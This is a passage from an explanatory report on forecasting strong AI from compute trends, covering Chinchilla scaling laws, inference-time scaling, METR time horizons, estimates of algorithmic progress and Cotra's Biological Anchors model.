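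Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher was trained on about one. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the new rule, because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm.

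Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of the earlier mistake on how Kaplan's team measured short training runs. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team took the losses for short runs from the middle of long ones, before this had happened, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found another cause. Kaplan's team had left out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up much of a very small model. Simulating models of the same small sizes with the Chinchilla formula, and leaving out the same parameters, gave an exponent close to Kaplan's. A rule measured on small models can therefore be badly wrong for models a thousand times larger, even when the fit looks excellent.

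Developers no longer follow the 20-token rule closely. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers now deliberately train smaller models on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### From loss to usefulness

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them matter little. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether an answer is right, such as the sign in an equation. Raising the model's probability for those tokens from 10 to 90 per cent lowers the loss by 0.002. Making every token 1 per cent more probable would hardly be noticeable, but it lowers the loss by 0.01, more than four times as much.

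On long tasks, a small improvement in reliability can matter more than a large one. If a program has to get 100 steps right in a row, raising its reliability at each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises its chance of finishing from 37 to 90 per cent. Raising its reliability at each step from 80 to 90 per cent still leaves its chance of finishing below one in 30,000.

Chinchilla's exam results were just as uneven. Its loss, calculated from the formula, was only 0.057 lower than Gopher's. It scored 18 points higher than Gopher in conceptual physics, the same in machine learning and 5 points lower in college mathematics. Forecasters also underestimated how quickly overall scores would rise. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that figure in March 2022.

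A scaling law converts a target loss into an amount of compute, but it has no term for general intelligence. To find R, the compute that is enough for strong AI, this way, we would need to know which loss to aim for, and nobody does. If strong AI appeared at a loss of 1.80, the Chinchilla constants would put R at about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it appeared at 1.75, R would be almost 60 times larger. A model with a loss of exactly E would predict text as well as possible, which might take great intelligence. But we can't tell from the formula how much intelligence a model needs to reach a higher loss, or whether predicting text well is enough to do a scientist's job.

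The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the laws are a poor argument for scaling. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he pointed out that with Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. This is hard to see on the graphs because their axes are logarithmic. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this was "a pretty bad scaling relationship". But his figure depends on Kaplan's formula, which has no minimum loss. Chinchilla's formula has a minimum, E, of 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.94, but a hundredfold increase would halve the part above E.

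Ord accepted that progress over time had been impressive, and that a model's economic value might grow much faster than its accuracy. He estimated that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before it, and users could easily tell the difference. The loss doesn't measure what that improvement is worth, so it can't by itself show whether the return on the extra compute was good.

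### Using more compute on each question

Developers can also use more compute when running a model, most simply by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 200-token answer, and about a hundred times as much if it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra tokens let it split a problem into steps, check them and start again.

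Repeated sampling means running the model many times on the same question. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance that at least one is right, and a hundred give 99.4 per cent. This works best when a computer can check the answers, for instance by running a program or verifying a proof. Without such a check, the user can take the most common answer, but that fails if the model usually makes the same mistake. A search also scores unfinished attempts and continues only the promising ones, much as AlphaGo did with positions in Go.

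Gains from longer reasoning often form a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI published one such chart in September 2024 for o1, its first model trained to reason at length. On AIME, a mathematics contest for very strong high-school students, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord found similar slopes for one of Anthropic's models and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. For other combinations of model and test, the gains levelled off earlier.

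OpenAI's chart also showed the effect of more reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to use long chains of reasoning. A hundredfold increase in this training raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the line was half as steep as the one for inference. Ord calculated that raising accuracy from 20 to 80 per cent would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

### Ord's cost argument and Epoch AI's reply

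Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over. Reinforcement learning had at first added perhaps 1 per cent to the cost of training, so developers could increase it tenfold almost for free. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of the training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each later one by nearly ten. He believed the leading companies were close to that point by October 2025. They would then have to rely on inference, and users pay for inference each time they use a model, whereas a company can spread the cost of training over all its users.

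Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He assumed that a hundredfold increase in ordinary training has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in inference, and cited Jones's experiments with the board game Hex as support. But in Hex, a tenfold increase in training replaced a 15-fold increase in search, so a hundredfold increase would replace only a 225-fold increase. Squaring that figure, as Ord does with his, gives about 50,000 instead of a million. That much training would still be very expensive, but the gap between the two figures shows how rough the estimate is.

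In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepted that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that the hardest tasks are costly at first, but argued that this cost falls quickly. In April 2025 a small OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December a newer model needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total price still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year, so a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years.

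Epoch AI also considered Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning too weak to support the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, there were few data points, and a better training algorithm had more than doubled the slope in another experiment. Epoch AI conceded that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in prices, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to fail on other tasks.

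Ord and Epoch AI can both be right about costs, because Ord is mostly concerned with the first system that can do a task and Epoch AI with the systems that follow. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that much of the progress on benchmarks came from more expensive models, while the price of any given score fell very quickly. If a new ability costs a hundred times too much when it first appears, and its price falls five- to tenfold a year, it becomes affordable in two to three years. For a forecast of strong AI, Ord's argument about costs would then mean a delay between the first demonstration and widespread use. His argument that further gains will require much more compute is a bigger threat to the forecast, and there isn't enough published data to tell whether it is right.

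### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To see what all this compute has bought over the years, researchers need a measure that covers both old and new models. A single benchmark won't do, because early models score near zero and a few years later the best ones get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, then chose the values that best fit this formula:

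score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which isn't quite true. Anthropic's models, for example, did better on programming than the formula predicted and worse on a test involving images.

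Epoch AI rescales the results and publishes them as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, while training compute has grown about fivefold a year and algorithms have also improved. Steady gains on the index have therefore required exponentially growing inputs.

The index can't show how much of the rise came from training compute. Ho and colleagues scored GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. Yet GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, so the gain evidently came from other improvements.

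### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and tests models on the same ones. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner than a person would.

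| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. A correction in March lowered some recent figures by up to a fifth. In the January data, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year) but every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). Later estimates, including one by the British government's AI Security Institute, put the recent doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

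Some of that growth may come from spending more on each task, because METR lets a model use more compute until its results stop improving. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divided the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. By this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and the higher rate is as much as a human engineer costs. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Ord warned that he had only a few models to compare and that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

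*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that rising costs aren't always a sign of inefficiency. A task that takes a person ten times as long should use more compute, just as it would cost more in wages. Redwood estimates that the best models complete tasks at their 50 per cent horizon for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as horizons have grown. If that is right, the trend doesn't yet depend on unaffordable spending. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord said he wouldn't be surprised if horizons kept rising partly because of such spending.

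### Straight lines and exponential curves

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 126 to 150, while METR's horizon became 61 times as long. The index suggests steady progress and the horizon suggests explosive growth, although both describe the same two models. Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula connects the measures fairly well:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69c − 4.58)

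Adding a fixed amount to c multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. When c grows at the measured rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles about every four months.

The index is a kind of logarithmic scale, like Elo ratings in chess. Rearranging the formula for benchmark scores gives the odds of a correct answer: score / (1 − score) = e^(s(c − d)). Linear growth on the index is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in compute will produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between. The answer depends partly on the unit used to measure capabilities, which has to be chosen on grounds outside the data, such as what the work is worth.

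If the formula connecting the measures holds, a forecaster can extend either trend and get the same date for a one-month horizon and the corresponding index score, so the choice of unit matters little. It is harder to know which horizon or score would amount to strong AI, because a program that can do month-long software tasks half the time may still be unable to do many other jobs.

METR's series has also reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. It considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, because the best models succeed at most of the current tasks and few are long enough to show where they start to fail. If only ten tasks were that long, one more success would raise the measured success rate on them by ten percentage points. The result for Claude Mythos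 Preview is therefore only a lower bound, and METR will need longer tasks to show whether horizons have kept doubling at the same pace since early 2026.

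## Better algorithms and effective compute

Developers can also improve a model by making better use of their compute, as OpenAI evidently did with GPT-5. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. If a result that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 3 × 10²⁴ this year, the methods have become three times as efficient. Despite the name, most estimates also include gains from better training data.

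Effective compute is the amount of compute that a reference year's methods would need to match a training run's result. It equals the run's physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since that year. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP in the reference year and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later, when its methods are three times as efficient. The old methods would need 12 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new model, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. After a second year of growth at the same rates, physical compute has grown 16-fold, efficiency ninefold and effective compute 144-fold.

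In the formula for the crossing date, g is then 12 instead of 4, and getting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³⁰ takes 3.1 years instead of 5.5. This assumes that R is the compute strong AI would take with the reference year's methods. A forecaster could get the same date by keeping g at 4 and letting R fall by two thirds each year, but raising g and lowering R together would count the better algorithms twice.

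Measurement can also cause double counting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims expertise in training models, gives the hypothetical example of a company that buys more chips, which then drop from 60 to 40 per cent of their peak speed because they have to wait for each other. Its engineers later restore the speed to 60 per cent. This looks like a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but an outsider who counts the chips and assumes a constant 60 per cent has already included it in the estimate of computing power. The author suspects that Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold algorithmic progress a year includes some of this double counting.

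### How researchers measure the gain

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the most direct method, which was to train later networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and count the operations. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of test photographs. By 2019 a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute to do the same, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs and used half as many operations per pass. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

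This measurement depends on minor choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied OpenAI's estimate of 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

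For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining old systems. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted the Chinchilla formula to their losses, but replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective values that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

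Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is the reference year, and p and q are the rates of progress that best fit the data. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two gains multiply, and efficiency grows by a factor of e^(p + q) each year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. People usually round this to 3.

The formula assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the best methods tended to use the least compute, the fit would attribute too little of the improvement to compute and too much to the passage of time. If they tended to use the most, the error would be reversed. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that, because of this bias, true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

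Ho, Denain and colleagues made a newer estimate in December 2025, using capability scores they had derived from many benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability is k × log(training compute) + b, where k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. From the growth of b, they estimated that better methods were worth about six times as much compute each year. But Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, points out that k rests on only 12 of Meta's Llama models, and the estimate depends heavily on k. Suppose better methods add 0.4 points a year. If ten times the compute adds 0.5 points, the methods are worth a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6. If it adds only 0.25 points, they are worth 10^1.6, or about 40.

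### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's own analysis, which MIRI published, covered models from 2023 to 2025 and their average scores on ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold a year on an average weighted by his judgement of the lines. The rates for individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some lines were fitted to only two or three models.

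| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | accuracy on photographs | 1.7 times | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss on standard texts | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, after a later update |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | capability from many benchmarks | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | average of ten benchmarks | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around his overall guess of 20 |

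Scher measured how fast developers catch up with a level of performance that somebody has already reached. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it uses more compute to run, which offsets part of the saving in training. Newer developers may also aim their training more closely at the benchmarks.

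Followers have another advantage, because they can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed for the best existing abilities, but it can't show what 10²⁶ FLOP would produce.

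Forecasting the first strong AI requires the rate of progress at the frontier, whereas the catch-up rate is more useful for predicting how soon others could copy it. The frontier rate is harder to measure, because it requires knowing what old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them. Ho's best guess for overall progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between twofold and fiftyfold. He finds this estimate puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

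### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implied between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of those years, and found that together these reduced the compute needed only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

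They then compared designs at different scales. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, can access any earlier token directly. The part of the loss that training can reduce was proportional to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is training compute.

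This small difference in the exponents has large effects. According to the fitted curves, a transformer needs about a seventh of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a fiftieth to match one trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP, and about a 340th to match one trained with 10²² FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this advantage by 1.9, even if nobody improves the transformer.

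Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold total gain from new methods. The change to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's contributed 3.7, and everything else combined contributed 2.6. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from all the new methods, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

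If this is right, no single multiplier can describe algorithmic progress, because the gain depends on compute. Its growth rate also depends on the method used for comparison. One example is a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, what the earlier reading treated as a steady flow of new inventions was really the growing advantage of one old invention.

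The mistake of using a single multiplier for algorithmic progress would matter most in a forecast where compute growth slows, because the multiplier would stay at threefold a year. On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.5-fold a year when compute grows fourfold a year, but only 1.1-fold when compute grows at the pace of Moore's law. New inventions would have to supply the rest of the threefold gain.

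The evidence for this is still thin. The experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP each, so extrapolating to more than 10²² means extending the curves by over four orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter could lower the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or raise it to as much as about 36,000. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues had tried formulas in which the exponents changed, and these predicted the losses of models left out of the fit almost as well as their main formula did. The historical data alone can't rule out either account.

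### Better data

Developers can also improve a model by training it on better text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions, with Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions. Better data therefore raises benchmark scores considerably but reduces the loss on a fixed text much less, which may be one reason the newer estimates are higher.

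Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from newer model designs and newer training text by combining versions of each from different years between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text made training 12 times as efficient and the newest design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together gave about a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate gains. Small models may benefit especially from clean text because they have little capacity for anything else, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

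A practical example gives a similarly modest rate. In 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2's performance for $73 of computing, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 had cost seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold cheaper hardware, 8-fold better data, 5-fold better learning methods and 2.5-fold better engineering. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9 times a year. GPT-2 is again a small model, for which Gundlach and colleagues would expect slow progress.

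### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Compute and algorithms improved in the same years, so it is hard to tell whether one would have improved without the other. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributed about 45 per cent of the progress in image classification to compute, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to data. This split treats the three as separate causes, but if a new method makes each extra unit of compute more useful, part of the progress is due to both, and how to divide that part is a matter of convention.

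Researchers may also need more compute to discover that a new method works. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory wasn't a problem, and its value became clear only when models grew. Similarly, the mistake that the Chinchilla rule corrected did little harm until training runs became very large, so people running small experiments had little reason to look for it. Conversely, Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones.

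Josephson and his colleagues tested three methods that help at every scale and found a combined gain of 3.5-fold on a model with 165 million parameters. Drawing on the literature, they estimated that the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and concluded that methods that depend on scale had produced almost all the historical gains. But discovering such methods doesn't necessarily take a huge computer. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips and could already see the transformer's steeper curve. They knew what to look for, but the researcher Tom Davidson argues that companies can also find such methods by extrapolating from small experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed although few organisations can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that an experiment a leading company considers small may use hundreds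 of H100s.

DeepSeek-V3 is evidence for both sides. The Chinese company DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips because of American export controls. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's strong results to better methods, including a mixture of experts and arithmetic with shorter numbers. Scarce compute evidently didn't stop DeepSeek from improving its algorithms, and may have encouraged it to do so. But the final run alone used about 2,000 chips for almost two months, not counting earlier experiments, and Josephson says the most important of these methods work best at large scale.

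Other fields offer a cleaner comparison. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider on programs that solve logic puzzles. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many puzzles as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Better algorithms clearly helped even without faster hardware, although their inventors had faster hardware to test them on. In language models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute. Ho converts this improvement to a gain of two to five times a year. But gpt-oss-20b may have learned partly from larger models, so this could be catch-up progress.

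New ideas can probably improve efficiency at a fixed level of compute, but more slowly than the headline rates suggest. This matters because AI systems might do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. If efficiency grows by a factor of 2^r each time cumulative research effort doubles, and r is greater than 1, this feedback could make progress accelerate even on a fixed supply of chips. Ho says published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. A higher measured rate of progress would raise these estimates, but they credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for that would lower them.

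### Google DeepMind's factor of ten

In their 2026 report for Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the compute that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The result is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call this conservative, but warn that every factor is uncertain and that the true rate could be much larger or smaller. Their factor for algorithms agrees with the 2024 estimate for language models. They also cite Hernandez and Brown as a source for it, although that study measured a factor of only 1.7 a year.

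If the yearly gain from better algorithms is the 2.1-fold that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, rather than 3-fold, effective compute grows 7.9-fold a year. With the 6-fold gain from the benchmark study, it grows 22.5-fold a year. Over ten years, effective compute grows by nine orders of magnitude at the lower rate and thirteen and a half at the higher one.

Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency mainly to many small improvements, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite, and the difference matters if spending stops growing. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would together still give 4.5-fold growth a year if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. But if most of the algorithmic gain comes from using old inventions at ever larger scale, that gain would shrink too, and total growth could fall much closer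 to the 1.5-fold a year that comes from cheaper hardware.

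## Biological Anchors and later compute-based forecasts

Forecasting when strong AI will arrive from the growth of effective compute also requires an estimate of R, the amount that strong AI needs. Moravec and Kurzweil started from the brain's speed, which helps estimate the compute needed to run a mind but not to produce one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training compute in a forecast usually called Bio Anchors. She used biology to derive several estimates, which were many orders of magnitude apart, and gave each one a probability. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, called it the forecast he found most informative, but Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux".

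She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning a trained model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. This differs slightly from the definition of strong AI, but as Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, such a model would probably have to be about as smart as a human, so the forecast is close enough to compare with the others.

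### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. The table lists her anchors as Epoch AI summarises them. Each weight is the probability she gave to that anchor being the right guide.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight | Median, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
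| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 15% | 10³² |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with feedback after hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after weeks or years | 20% | 10³⁷ |
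| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They start from a model that does about as much computation as a brain for each "subjective second", which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. For text, that is three or four words. The horizon is the amount of data the model must process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but it might be months for a model that learns to run a company. Training compute is then

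operations per subjective second × horizon in subjective seconds × number of data points

Suppose a model does 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and has to learn from 10¹⁴ data points. With a horizon of 30,000 subjective seconds (just over eight hours), training takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. These round numbers were chosen to match the median for medium horizons. A horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much compute. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, and named horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

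Cotra estimated the number of data points from the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had published that year, assuming that a model with N parameters needs data in proportion to N^0.8. The Chinchilla result later suggested data in proportion to N, so a model a thousand times larger would need a thousand times as much data instead of 250 times. One reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) argued that the same result could also lower the requirement. A brain can't double its training data without living twice as long, so it may be much larger than it would need to be if more data were easy to get. A smaller network trained on more data might then do just as well.

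### From a requirement to a date

The other half of the model forecasts how much effective compute the largest training run can use. Cotra assumed that in 2025 this run would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She expected spending to then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed about as often.

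These inputs give a rough date for the medium-horizon anchor. Algorithmic progress from 2020 to 2025 makes each operation worth four in 2020, so the largest run of 2025 has an effective compute of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To reach 3 × 10³⁴, it must double about 24 times. Spending contributes half a doubling a year, and prices and algorithms contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.5, a year. Spending reaches its limit of roughly $210 billion, 1% of the approximately $21 trillion the American economy produced in 2020, after 15 years, when effective compute has doubled 20 times. The last four doublings must come from prices and algorithms alone and take another five years, so effective compute reaches the anchor in about 2045.

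The same arithmetic gives 2027 for the lifetime anchor, 2037 for short horizons, 2056 for long horizons and the 2070s for the evolution anchor. The dates fall within about half a century of each other, although the compute requirements differ by as much as thirteen orders of magnitude.

The model calculates a probability for a given year by comparing that year's supply with the whole range of possible requirements. The supply in 2050 is a few times 10³⁵ FLOP, and Cotra thought there was a 47 per cent chance that this would be enough. Her probability was 8 per cent by 2030 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The probability levels off well below 100 per cent because prices eventually stop falling and because some of the possible requirements are too high ever to be met.

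Cotra thought her model overestimated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated the chance by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. By 2022 her own median forecast had moved to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030.

### Passing the lifetime anchor

If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed is right, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as many, and Grok 4 is not a strong AI. So the simplest version of the anchor, that this much computation is enough to train a human-level mind with current methods, is almost certainly wrong.

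Cotra expected this because she thought machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She noted that otherwise AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, would already have had a substantial chance of being transformative. Epoch AI reports her median as 10²⁷ FLOP before her final adjustments and 10²⁸ after them. Grok 4 used a twentieth of the adjusted median in physical operations. But the anchor refers to the methods of 2020, and if algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since then, Grok 4's effective compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, twelve times the adjusted median.

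The failure has several possible explanations. The brain may do far more computation than Carlsmith thought, evolution may have done much of the learning before birth, or present training methods may waste most of the computation they use. If the last is true, a much better method could still produce strong AI with 10²⁴ operations. The failure also changes Cotra's overall forecast little, since removing the lifetime anchor and sharing its 5 per cent weight among the others lowers the chance by 2050 only from 47 to about 44 per cent.

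### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, progress continues at a fixed rate until a transformative AI system appears. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy let AI speed up its own development before that point. He kept the premise that some amount of compute would have been enough to train such a system with the ideas of 2020, given two to five years for experts to experiment, and took 10³⁶ FLOP as his central figure. He then assumed that AI would take over work gradually as effective compute increased. In his central case, effective compute must grow by two orders of magnitude to go from systems that can do 1 per cent of cognitive tasks to systems that can do 20 per cent, and by another four to reach 100 per cent.

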